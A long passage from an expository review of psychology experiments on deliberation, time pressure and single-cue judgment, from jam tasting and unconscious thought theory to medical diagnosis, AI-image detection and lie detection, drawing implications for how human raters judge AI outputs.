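Evaluating every attribute instead made the students' judgments more moderate, so their ratings differed less between options. Almost any course has some good points and some bad ones, and a person who has considered all of them may conclude that every course is fairly good. Smaller differences between ratings make it easier for random variation to put two options in the wrong order, though they don't do so by themselves. Suppose a judge's ratings vary at random by about one point. If the judge's average ratings of two options are two points apart, the better one gets the higher score about 92%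 of the time. If the gap shrinks to half a point with the same random variation, that falls to 64%. Scoring many attributes might also reduce the random variation, which would partly offset the effect of the smaller gap.

### Changing one's mind forty minutes later

Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis tested how deliberation affects the consistency of people's ratings in a 2009 paper, summarised in Kellogg Insight's *The Downside of Deliberating* (2010). Students tasted jellybeans and rated the flavors, either by recording their first reaction or by thinking hard and explaining their ratings in writing. Forty minutes later they repeated the task. The students who had thought hard and explained their ratings were less consistent between the two rounds than those who had recorded their first reaction.

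In another of the experiments, 90 people rated six apartments from written descriptions. People who deliberated were as consistent as those who did not when a description listed three attributes, but less consistent when it listed nine. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis conclude that people who deliberate over many attributes weigh them differently from one occasion to the next. In the lens model, this would lower Rs, the judge's consistency.

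In the experiment that tested whether lower consistency reduces accuracy, 73 people rated eight paintings, half from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Those who deliberated were less consistent but just as good at telling the good paintings from the bad. Lower consistency ought to reduce accuracy, but the loss may have been too small to detect with 73 people, or the two museums' paintings may have been so different that a little inconsistency didn't matter. In *Deliberation versus intuition*, by contrast, people who reasoned about modern paintings judged their quality less accurately.

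Such inconsistency is probably a smaller problem for AI training than a bias that pushes raters towards the same easily named feature, because averaging over many raters removes much of the inconsistency but not the shared bias.

### Newell and Shanks's objections

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt most claims that people decide better without conscious thought. One of their objections to the jam study, in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, is that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of them, so they were explaining tastes that they partly had to recall. According to a footnote in the original paper, five participants instead gave their reasons after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Such a small group provides only a hint, but the result resembles the lineup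 results, in which late descriptions did more harm than early ones.

Newell and Shanks also suspect that students felt pressure to be consistent. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, and they may have adjusted the ratings to fit if they expected the experimenters to compare the two. This would explain the result without assuming that the students had hidden knowledge of jam. Raters who must justify their scores face the same pressure, so the result would still matter for the design of rating procedures.

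Expert taste is also a debatable standard, since a student who likes sweet, runny jam is not making a mistake. Newell and Shanks make the same complaint in *Unconscious influences on decision making* about experiments on choosing cars, where the researchers' definition of the best car gave cup holders as much weight as fuel economy. The jam experts' ratings were less arbitrary, since students who rated the jams without analysing them agreed with the experts fairly well. Still, the study shows only that writing reasons moved people away from expert opinion, not that it made them wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a preference that changes after reflection could be better informed, though they argue that such changes can have negative consequences.

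No one appears to have replicated the jam or course studies on the scale of the lineup project. The jam result comes from 49 students and five jams, and the experiments on paintings, which are the closest to a replication, give conflicting results on accuracy. Relying on the figure of 0.11 would therefore be unwise.

The jam study also draws on Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 claim that people often don't know why they prefer what they prefer. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to choose the pair on the far right and said it was better quality. Newell and Shanks reply that the shoppers may have been describing their reasoning correctly. Someone who examines the pairs from left to right, and switches whenever the next is no worse, will end up with the last one while thinking only about quality. Newell and Shanks also cite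 a study in which interviewers asked flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the stated policy predicted their judgments better than statistical weights fitted to their past decisions. People can report their reasons better than the jam study suggests, at least in a careful interview about work they know well.

### What might carry over to judging text

None of these experiments used AI answers, so we can only infer how their results apply to raters. Harm from fading memory probably does not occur in most rating tasks, because the answer stays on the screen and a rater can reread a paragraph before criticising it. It might occur when a rater assesses a very long conversation or several hours of an AI agent's work and writes the justification at the end. Taking notes along the way would be an easy precaution.

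Explaining also seems to do less harm when words suit the task. According to Chin and Schooler, thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, which require a sudden change of view, but not at problems they could solve by step-by-step analysis. Describing a wine made people worse at recognising it only if they drank wine but had no training in it. Trained tasters had the vocabulary to describe it, and people who never drank wine had little tasting skill to disrupt. A rater who knows the subject and writes down why a step in a proof fails is more like the trained taster than the untrained drinker.

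Raters need relevant knowledge to benefit from explaining before they judge. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed complex cases either immediately or after a structured review. The review made expert doctors' diagnoses about 50% more accurate, but novices did worse with it than when they answered immediately. Having to explain why a medical answer is right could likewise make an unqualified rater's judgment worse.

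Judgments of tone, insight or helpfulness are more like those in the jam study, because the reasons for them are harder to state. The most relevant experiment is probably one by Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, also reviewed by Chin and Schooler, because its participants judged written material. They rated how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs shared only surface details such as names and places, while others had the same underlying structure. People who listed reasons for their ratings were worse at telling the two kinds apart. A rater who has to distinguish a sound argument from one that only looks sound faces a similar problem.

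The people who listed reasons in that experiment also rated every pair of stories higher, whereas people who described the robber became less willing to pick anyone from a lineup. Asking raters to write before they judge could therefore make them more lenient or stricter, and it is hard to predict which. A trial that asks raters for written reasons needs to include wrong answers as well as right ones, just as the lineup experiments needed lineups without the robber.

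## Experiments that limit time or distract the judge

Researchers can also study deliberation by restricting it, either by giving people less time or by distracting them. The best-known experiments of this kind seemed to show that people facing a complicated choice chose better after a few minutes on a puzzle than after a few minutes thinking about the choice.

### Choosing after a distraction

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, proposed that people have two modes of thought. Conscious thought can follow exact rules, such as a maximum price, but it handles only a little information at a time and tends to give some facts too much weight. Unconscious thought continues while a person attends to something else, and although it is less precise, it can supposedly combine many facts and weigh them well. If so, people should think carefully about simple purchases,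 such as oven gloves, and leave complex ones, such as a car or a house, to unconscious thought.

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, tested this prediction with four imaginary cars. Participants read 12 facts about each car. Three quarters of the facts about the best car were favorable, compared with half for two of the others and a quarter for the worst. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the four minutes solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose afterwards. Moi and Shanks report that about 60% of the distracted participants chose the best car, compared with about 25% of those who had thought about the choice. When participants read only four facts per car, those who thought consciously usually chose well.

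A random guess among four cars is right 25% of the time. Taken at face value, the result means that four minutes of thought left people with no useful knowledge of what they had just read, which is hard to believe. Each group had only 18 to 22 members, so a gap of 35 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. The car experiment also lacked a group that chose immediately, which an earlier experiment with apartments had included, so there is no way to tell whether distraction helped or deliberation harmed.

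The same paper included a study of real shoppers. A few weeks after their purchase, IKEA customers were more satisfied if they had thought little about it, while customers of a department store selling simpler goods were more satisfied if they had thought a lot. The study had only 27 shoppers from each shop, and they chose how long to think. Someone who can't find a sofa they like will probably think for longer and end up less happy with the one they buy.

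Other laboratories got mixed results. Moi and Shanks report that a 2011 meta-analysis of 92 studies by Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues found an average advantage for distraction of g = 0.22, where g is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. At 0.22, a randomly chosen distracted person would do better than a randomly chosen deliberator about 56% of the time. Strick and colleagues thought the effect was real but depended on conditions, including whether the distracting task was a word search or an anagram.

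Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues then ran a large replication (*On making the right choice*, 2015) under the conditions the meta-analysis had identified as most favorable. Each of 399 students made one choice after deliberating and another after doing a word search for three minutes. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after distraction, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the true effect had been as large as the 2011 estimate, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

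Nieuwenstein and colleagues also gathered 61 published comparisons. Twelve significantly favored distraction, four significantly favored deliberation, and 45 showed no significant difference. The results in favor of distraction came from small studies. The average effect was g = 0.15 in favor of distraction, but small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, perhaps because journals were less willing to publish them. Correcting for the missing studies reduced g to 0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). The correction relies on a guess about what those studies would have found, so the replication is better evidence, but neither shows a clear advantage for distraction.

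*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also found no overall benefit from unconscious thought in medical decisions, and Moi and Shanks found none in lie detection. According to Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022), publications on the theory have slowly declined since 2011, although citations have kept rising.

The replication also tested how long people need to deliberate. Half of the students had to think for exactly three minutes, while the other half could stop when they liked. The second group stopped after 23 seconds on average and chose the best option about as often as the first (56.9%, compared with 59.4%). Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had formed an opinion while reading, and afterwards either remembered it or looked for support for it. The students who had to think for three minutes were no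 more confident than the others, though one might expect them to be if they had spent that time looking for support.

During those three minutes, the screen showed only the names and pictures of the cars and apartments, not the facts about them, so the students had nothing to check. Raters of AI outputs can usually reread the answer, so the experiments give no reason to distract them before they decide. But the experiments also don't show that raters would waste extra time if they had the text in front of them.

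### Deadlines, caps and minimum times

Some experiments set a deadline for each verdict, while others cap the total time for a batch. A judge with ten seconds per item gets no extra time for a hard one, but a judge with a total cap can hurry through easy items to save time for hard ones. A generous cap may also have little effect. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, one group had 15 minutes for a set of written cases and the other had 30. The groups' error scores did not differ significantly. But the first group averaged 52 seconds per case and the second 68, so if both had the same cases, the second group probably used no more than about 20 of its 30 minutes.

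A tight time limit affects slow workers most. *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students* reports that slow students do as well as fast ones on average when everyone can finish, but look less able if the exam ends before they finish. A company that compares raters after a timed batch could likewise mistake slow raters for less able ones.

Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler compared a deadline with a minimum wait before answering, in an experiment described in Technology Networks' *Against the clock people tell you what you want to hear*. People answered ten yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they were always a good listener, in under 11 seconds, in over 11 seconds, or in their own time. The hurried group gave more socially desirable answers than either of the others. Its difference from the group without limits suggests that hurrying, rather than waiting, changed people's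 answers. However, these people were describing themselves, and a rater has less reason to make an AI's answer look good.

Finally, experimenters may let people choose their own pace and record how long they take. This is easy to do, but it can't show how the same people would have judged with more or less time.

### News headlines

In the experiment on news headlines by Bago and colleagues, participants had seven seconds to give a first verdict while remembering the positions of five dots in a four-by-four grid. This memory load uses up some of the attention needed for deliberation.

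The published regression coefficients suggest that when participants reconsidered without the dots or the deadline, the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third, while the odds for a true headline hardly changed. If participants had only become more cautious, they would have rejected more true headlines too. A preliminary study with 623 people and politically neutral headlines also found that deliberation made people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

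The pattern is slightly different when the hurried first verdicts are compared with those of a separate group that answered only once, at their own pace. Pressure again made people believe more false headlines. It also made them reject more true headlines that went against their politics, but not more of those that suited them. A hurried judge may therefore be more likely to reject a correct answer they dislike.

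Bago and colleagues chose a seven-second deadline because people in a pre-test took that long, on average, to read a headline. Many participants may therefore have had little time left after reading, and their first verdicts may have suffered as much from hasty reading as from a lack of reflection. Because participants faced the dots and the deadline together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

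*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* tested time pressure without the dots. Accuracy fell by three points because people became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, while their general leaning towards "true" or "false" stayed the same. Familiar and politically congenial headlines still had an advantage under pressure. Rushing people seems to have made their judgments less precise without pushing them further in one direction, which would make the errors easier to reduce by averaging over several judges.

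### Photographs and AI-generated images

In the largest experiment on judging time, visitors to a public website decided whether images were real photographs or AI-generated (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*). The main phase collected about 540,000 responses to 450 AI-generated images and 149 photographs. After a visitor's first five images, the site chose at random how long to show each further image.

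| Time visible | AI images identified correctly | Photographs identified correctly | AI images on which viewers did no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 17% |

Viewers' sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 with one second of viewing to 1.5 with five seconds and nearly 1.7 with twenty. Viewers with unlimited time did no better on AI images than those with twenty seconds.

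The averages hide large differences between images. For one AI-generated image, accuracy rose from 27% after one second of viewing to 70% after twenty. Combining more rushed judgments can't always make up for the lack of time. Most one-second viewers got this image wrong, so a majority vote would have been wrong too, even with more viewers.

Kamali and colleagues also found that unlimited time improved detection most for images with functional flaws, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. These flaws often appear away from the main subject and take some knowledge of the object to notice. Extra time helped less with waxy skin or malformed hands, which people can often see at a glance. Accuracy on real photographs did not improve after five seconds, perhaps because they have no such flaws to find.

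These figures apply to images from 2024 that the researchers chose for their realism from a pool of more than 3,000, and the analysis excluded any that over 90% of viewers judged correctly. Newer image generators make fewer visible mistakes, so extra seconds may now help less. The experiment limited how long people could look at an image rather than how long they could think about it, so its results concern gathering evidence from the image. For someone rating text, the closest equivalent is reading the whole answer.

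### Medical diagnosis

Doctors are a useful comparison because many have had the practice and feedback that skilled intuition requires. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates and found that faster diagnoses were more often right (the correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.54). But the participants chose their own pace, so this doesn't show that speed made them more accurate.

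In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues told 96 residents (doctors in specialist training) to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The two groups came from different years, so they may have differed in other ways.

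Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, removed that weakness by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The fast group took 55 seconds per case and the slow group 73, again with no difference in accuracy. Interruptions added about eight seconds per case but did not affect accuracy either. Experience did make a difference, as the emergency physicians were right 71% of the time and took 54 seconds per case, while the residents were right 43% of the time and took 65.

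In these experiments, asking doctors to take more care added about 20 seconds per case, and they could not order tests or look anything up. A resident who has never learned to recognise a disease won't learn to in 20 more seconds. The time pressure was also mild, since the fast groups still had close to a minute per case and no strict deadline. A much shorter limit could well do harm.

How a case is presented may matter more than a modest change in the time allowed. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, changing how a case was framed affected how likely emergency physicians were to identify a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not.

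### Why slow answers are often wrong

In both groups that Norman and colleagues studied, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones, but telling people to slow down did not make them less accurate. Wrong diagnoses probably took longer because hard cases both take more time and produce more errors.

Suppose a judge checks 50 easy answers, spending 10 seconds on each and judging 95% correctly, and 50 hard ones, spending 30 seconds on each and judging 60% correctly. The correct verdicts take about 18 seconds on average, and the wrong ones about 28. Suppose also that after only 10 seconds, the judge would have been right on half of the hard answers. The slow verdicts are then the most likely to be wrong, even though the extra time made them more accurate. A ten-second deadline would eliminate the slow mistakes but lower overall accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%.

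Comparing people on the same case doesn't fully solve the problem, because a case can be easy for one doctor and hard for another. In the study by Sherbino and colleagues, faster doctors were more accurate on 23 of the 25 cases. But on 19 of the cases, doctors with more experience of that diagnosis were also more accurate. A doctor who has seen the disease before may recognise it immediately, while one who hasn't may search for longer and get it wrong.

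Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared how long each of 117 residents took on correct and wrong diagnoses. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129. Because the study compared residents with themselves, better doctors being faster doesn't fully explain the gap. Staal and colleagues accept that case difficulty could explain part of it but doubt that it explains all of it, because the residents' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

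That argument is weak. The poor match came from comparing residents with each other. Those who were more confident overall were not more accurate overall. But within their own cases, residents were about 12 points more confident (on a 100-point scale) in the diagnoses they got right, and they rated those cases as less complex. They seem to have had some idea of which cases were hard for them and may have spent longer on those.

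Self-chosen times can also mislead in the other direction. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) analysed an online quiz in which 165 people sorted images into real and AI-generated. They were right 53.76% of the time and took 7.33 seconds per image. Quick answers were close to chance, and accuracy rose with viewing time. This agrees with the randomised results of Kamali and colleagues, but the quiz alone could not have shown that looking longer improves accuracy, because people who cared more about their score may have looked longer and known more about AI images.

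### Time limits for judges of AI outputs

A deadline will probably lower accuracy if it stops judges from reading the answer or making a check they know how to make. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read once. A judge who must choose between them in two minutes will decide partly on length, layout and tone, because those are visible without reading everything. Time limits should therefore depend on the length of the material, because a single limit for every item will restrict judges most on long answers.

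Past that point, the medical results suggest that some extra time makes little difference unless the judge can use it to find something new, such as an error in another step of a proof. Experts may need less time than novices, but a developer should confirm this on answers already known to be right or wrong before shortening anyone's time limit.

Time limits can sometimes improve judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues studied paid online workers who judged how relevant documents were, a task much closer to rating AI outputs than diagnosis is. *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (Maddalena, 2017) reports that time limits unexpectedly improved the quality of the judgments in a series of four experiments. Perhaps the limits kept the workers' attention on the task. The benefit may not extend to checking facts, because people can often judge relevance from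 a quick skim but usually have to read all of a long answer to find one false sentence.

A minimum time would stop raters from clicking through without reading, but it can't make them check anything. Students who had to think for three minutes did no better than those who stopped after 23 seconds. Asking raters to verify one specific claim would at least give them a definite task during that time.

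Recorded times are still useful even if slowness doesn't cause errors. If a rater takes unusually long over an answer, the answer is probably hard for that rater, and a developer could send it to a second judge who knows the subject better. Telling the first rater to work faster would remove this sign of difficulty without making the answer easier to judge.

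## Experiments on detecting lies by intuition, deliberation and single cues

People judging from a stranger's words and manner whether the stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, calculated this average from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2 and a slight bias towards believing the speaker.

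Some psychologists have proposed that people detect lies unconsciously, and that deliberating then makes their verdicts less accurate. Others have told judges to rate one feature of a statement and ignore the rest. Their experiments are relevant to rating AI outputs because people who rate those outputs often have to accept or reject a statement on its appearance alone.

### Poor judges or a weak signal

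Judges might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to find. Surveys seem to support the first explanation, since people in most countries wrongly say that liars avoid eye contact. But Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, combined studies of what judges respond to and found that eye contact correlated only weakly with their verdicts (−0.15). Judging someone to be lying correlated much more strongly with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) the person seemed.

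Hartwig and Bond then compared how strongly each of 57 cues correlated with lying and with being judged a liar. Cues that correlated more strongly with one tended to correlate more strongly with the other (r = 0.59), especially when both measures came from the same study (r = 0.72). So judges mostly use the right cues, but the cues are weak signs of lying. The average cue had a correlation of about 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with being judged a liar, which means that judges treat behavior as far more informative than it is.

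In terms of the lens model, the result was

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first number is accuracy, expressed as a correlation. The others measure how well the cues predict lying (Re), how well they predict the judges' verdicts (Rs), and how closely the judges' weighting of the cues matches the best weighting (G). Re averaged about 0.8 in Karelaia and Hogarth's survey of other judgment tasks, so the cues in lie detection are unusually weak.

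The estimate of 0.93 for G is the least certain of these numbers. Hartwig and Bond inferred it by division, assuming that the judges picked up nothing beyond the listed cues. If they picked up as much as judges do in other fields, G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. The accuracy of 0.21 is also hard to reconcile with 54% correct, because yes-or-no verdicts with that success rate correlate with the truth at only about 0.08 when half the statements are lies. The direct comparison of cues is better evidence that judges use roughly the right ones.

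If the signal is this weak, neither intuition nor deliberation can extract much from it, and judges need better evidence. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, told some judges about the speaker's incentive to lie, and those judges separated lies from truths almost perfectly. This is close to a best case, because the researchers had developed an incentive that predicted lying. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, similarly notes that the 54% figure applies when judges watch a speaker in real time, half the statements are lies, and the judges have no evidence to check or knowledge of motives.

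### The case for intuition

*Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?* (Albrechtsen, 2007) reports two studies that limited deliberation in different ways. In the first, some people watched a three-minute statement and others saw only three five-second clips from it. In the second, some did another task while watching, some only watched, and some had to give reasons for their verdicts. Albrechtsen concluded that intuitive judges were more accurate than deliberative ones. A 2009 article by Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa reported the same two comparisons, with 80 and 120 participants.

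The most extensive support comes from five experiments by Reinhard and colleagues (2013), in *Unconscious processes improve lie detection*. They predicted from unconscious thought theory that distraction would help. In the first experiment, 66 people watched eight men describe an internship, which some of the men had invented. One group knew from the start that some speakers would lie, and judged them straight after the videos. The other groups learned this only afterwards, then spent three minutes either thinking about the speakers or searching for nonsense words in a puzzle. The people who did the puzzle were the most accurate, and the next three experiments had similar results.

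The fifth experiment looked for the reason. Distracted judges' verdicts correlated with five cues, including fidgeting and silent pauses, and four of the five were valid signs of lying or honesty. The other groups' verdicts correlated with two cues each, none of them valid. If this is right, deliberation impairs lie detection by narrowing attention to a few invalid cues.

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014) tested whether people can detect lies unconsciously. They filmed interviews with people who denied stealing $100, half of whom had taken it. Viewers who judged directly who was lying did no better than chance. The researchers then flashed a suspect's photograph for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for viewers to notice, and asked them to sort words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories. Viewers sorted words about honesty faster after a truth-teller's face and words about deceit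 faster after a liar's. The researchers took this as evidence that people recognise liars unconsciously.

In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) expected distrust to make people deliberate. They told 93 students to narrow or widen their eyes while watching videos, because a small pilot study had found that people who narrowed their eyes trusted others less. The students who narrowed their eyes rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars (4.15 and 3.27 on a seven-point scale). Those who widened their eyes rated liars as more deceitful (4.22, compared with 3.27 for truth-tellers).

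A second study, with 54 students and a control group, found the same reversal under distrust, but the trusting students could not tell liars from truth-tellers. Distrustful students who saw an honest person cited more false signs of lying as reasons for their judgments, which partly explained their mistakes.

These studies are weak evidence about deliberation, because Stel and colleagues did not measure how much anyone deliberated. The second study used only four silent clips and had about nine students for each combination of instruction and speaker. With so few speakers, the result could depend on how those people behaved. For example, a judge who looks for fidgeting will do badly if the honest speaker is the one who fidgets.

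### Replications and reanalyses

In Reinhard and colleagues' first experiment, the people who judged straight after the videos had watched them knowing that some speakers would lie, while the others had watched without knowing this. The comparison was flawed because the groups differed in more than how they thought afterwards. Moi and Shanks removed this difference in two online experiments with 226 people in total by telling nobody about lying until the videos had ended.

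| Sensitivity (d′) | Judged at once | After a puzzle | After three minutes' thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Second experiment | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. In a direct comparison, the data were about five times more likely if distraction had no benefit than if it had one. Deliberation came last both times, but by too little to show that it does harm.

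The negative values in the first experiment mean that people believed the liars slightly more often than the truth-tellers. Moi and Shanks suspect that their actors were too convincing. Each actor had told a true holiday story first and could draw on it when inventing a false one. For the second experiment, they told new actors to show some of the cues that Reinhard and colleagues' distracted judges had relied on, such as shifting posture and pausing more when lying. Sensitivity rose in every group, but distraction still did not improve it.

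People in these experiments had to deliberate from memory, which may have put deliberation at a disadvantage. In the second of two laboratory studies in *Do Not Think Carefully?*, Wu, Mei and Yan (2019) showed the statements again to the people who were told to think. On video, these people were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% for people who had been distracted. On written transcripts, the figures were 62.9% and 58.0%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 35 people in each group. Of the distraction experiments, this one is the closest to rating text on a screen, and distraction did not help. It leaves open whether rereading while deliberating gives a small benefit.

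Wu and colleagues calculate that distraction improved accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points in the five original experiments. Their own first study compared distraction with immediate verdicts and found a difference of 0.3 points, with both groups about 48% accurate.

Evidence on short clips is also mixed. The thesis *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection* assigned 262 people to clips of different lengths, from five seconds to the full recording. Length made no significant difference to how well they told liars from truth-tellers. Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, cite another study in which short clips lowered accuracy, and one in which doing a second task lowered it. They argue that short clips mainly direct attention to how people look and move, which helps only if those cues are valid in the videos. Shortening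 a statement also removes evidence as well as time to think, so it is a poor test of intuition.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* explains a statistical problem with the reaction-time result. Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed the data to see whether reaction times could identify individual liars. Accuracy was close to chance at every cut-off time they tried. They compare this with guessing people's sex from their weight. Men are heavier on average, but the weights of men and women overlap so much that weight alone is a poor way to tell a person's sex.

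Levine objects to the same experiments because their control groups were unusually weak. Ten Brinke and colleagues' indirect measures had effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.27, compared with −0.23 and −0.01 for direct verdicts in the same experiments. But direct verdicts in Bond and DePaulo's review had an average effect of about 0.4, so the supposedly better unconscious measures did worse than direct verdicts usually do. An unusually weak control group can be an accident of sampling, and Levine treats it as a warning that a result may not replicate.

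### Asking about something other than lying

Much of the older evidence for hidden lie-detection ability comes from indirect questions. The researcher asks whether a speaker seems to be thinking hard, rather than whether the speaker is lying, and later counts a "yes" as a verdict of lying. In some studies these inferred verdicts were more accurate than direct ones, which suggested that people knew more about who was lying than they could say.

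Street and Vadillo point out that the researcher does the difficult part by choosing a question whose answer is correlated with lying. If liars in the videos do think harder, people who notice hard thinking will separate them from truth-tellers without any sense of who is lying. The method can fail if the researcher chooses a bad question. A meta-analysis by Bond, Levine and Hartwig, which Street and Vadillo cite, found that indirect judgments were less accurate than direct ones in roughly 80% of studies. The successful studies tended to ask about valid cues such as cooperativeness, and the unsuccessful ones about poor cues such as whether speakers shielded their faces.

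Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, think it is too soon to give up on these methods. They note that in studies of distraction, each judge saw at most ten statements. With eight statements, a judge has to get seven right before the score is clearly better than guessing, and the results may not hold for other speakers. The criticism is fair, but it applies as much to the experiments that supported intuition as to the replications. Sporer and Ulatowska also accept that almost none of this research has independent evidence of any unconscious process.

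Levine counts five experiments in favor of distraction and four against, and concedes that Reinhard and colleagues' results appear compelling. But the count is a poor guide, because Moi and Shanks had the better comparison between groups, and two laboratories failed to find an effect that should have been easy to see if it were as large as first reported. Distraction probably doesn't help people detect lies, and three minutes of extra thought doesn't seem to either.

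### Truth-default theory

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people miss lies in everyday life because they passively accept what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. This is usually sensible, because most communication is honest and people could hardly cooperate if they questioned every sentence. On this theory, disbelief takes deliberate thought, so a person who relies on intuition should be easier to fool.

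The theory fits Bond and DePaulo's averages, in which judges lean towards believing statements. It also implies that accuracy depends on the share of statements that are true. Judges who recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were honest, and about 48% of the time if nine in ten were lies.

The evidence that thinking reduces this lean towards belief is mixed. Moi and Shanks found this effect in their first experiment but not their second. In Wu and colleagues' first study, people who heard the statements leaned more towards belief after a distraction than when they judged at once, but people who watched them on video did not. Such experiments may be a poor test of the theory, because participants learn before judging that some speakers are lying, which alone should make them suspicious.

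Asking a rater to mark each AI answer as right or wrong gives a similar prompt, but a rater who only has to choose the more helpful of two answers may never ask whether either is false. Telling raters to be suspicious might help, but it could just make them reject more answers, whether true or false. In their review of earlier research, Stel and colleagues found that suspicion often makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths.

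### Rating detail and ignoring everything else

Organisations that want to catch liars have usually given their staff more cues to look for. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, a $900 million American program trained airport security staff to watch passengers for 92 signs. Another system has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn. According to *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023), such programs have had limited success. Most cues are nearly worthless, and people struggle to combine many conflicting signs into one verdict.

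Verschuere and colleagues tried the opposite approach in nine studies, telling people to judge only how detailed a statement was, or in some studies how verifiable it was, and to disregard everything else. Detail is probably the best-supported cue to lying. In the second and third studies, which were analysed together, 338 people read short accounts in which students described what they had been doing on campus. Half of the accounts were false, written by students who had just acted out the theft of an exam. Some readers rated how truthful each account was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only its detail or verifiability and did not know that the study was about lying.

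Readers who rated truthfulness gave true and false accounts almost the same average score (27 and 25 on a scale from −100 to 100), while readers who rated detail gave them 37 and 15. The effect size (d) was 0.06 for truthfulness and 1.11 for detail. Readers who rated verifiability did about as well as those who rated detail (d = 1.05). Unlike the sensitivity measure d′, this d compares the average gap between ratings of true and false accounts with how much that gap varies from one reader to another. At a d of 1.11, roughly 87% of readers would give true accounts the higher average rating, compared with 52% at 0.06. This does not mean that readers could classify 87% of accounts correctly.

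| Studies | Rating detail only | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, written accounts | d = 1.11 | Any cue: d = 0.06 |
| 4, interview transcripts | d = 0.75 | Any cue: d = 0.01 |
| 7, videos | d = 1.73 | Avoiding eye contact only: d = 0.21 |
| 8, transcripts | 58.9% correct | Four cues: 54.3% correct |
| 9, transcripts | 66.4% correct | Four cues: 59.1% correct |

The fifth study tested whether people would fall back on stereotypes about liars once they knew the purpose of the ratings. They did not, and their ratings of detail separated true statements from false ones about as well as before.

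In the sixth study, four interviewers questioned 23 honest and 21 lying people and judged them on the spot. They scored each statement's detail from 0 to 10 and followed a fixed rule of judging any score of six or more as true. They classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies correctly, or 79% of all statements. With 44 interviews, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but even the bottom of that range is well above the usual 54%. The study had no comparison group of interviewers working without the rule.

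These results are consistent with Hartwig and Bond's finding that the signal is usually weak, because that finding is an average across many kinds of lie and many sets of cues. Verschuere and colleagues chose a situation where truth-tellers had just done something and could describe it freely, which made detail a much better cue than usual. In some of these studies, trained coders had already found more detail in the true statements than in the false ones.

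### One cue or several

Studies 8 and 9 more directly compared using one cue with using several. Everyone rated how detailed the statements were, but one group also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory before deciding. The extra cues lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points in Study 8 and 7.3 in Study 9. Verschuere and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people rated statements on 11 cues. Those people correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but they failed to use this cue, the most useful one, in their final verdicts, which were no better than chance.

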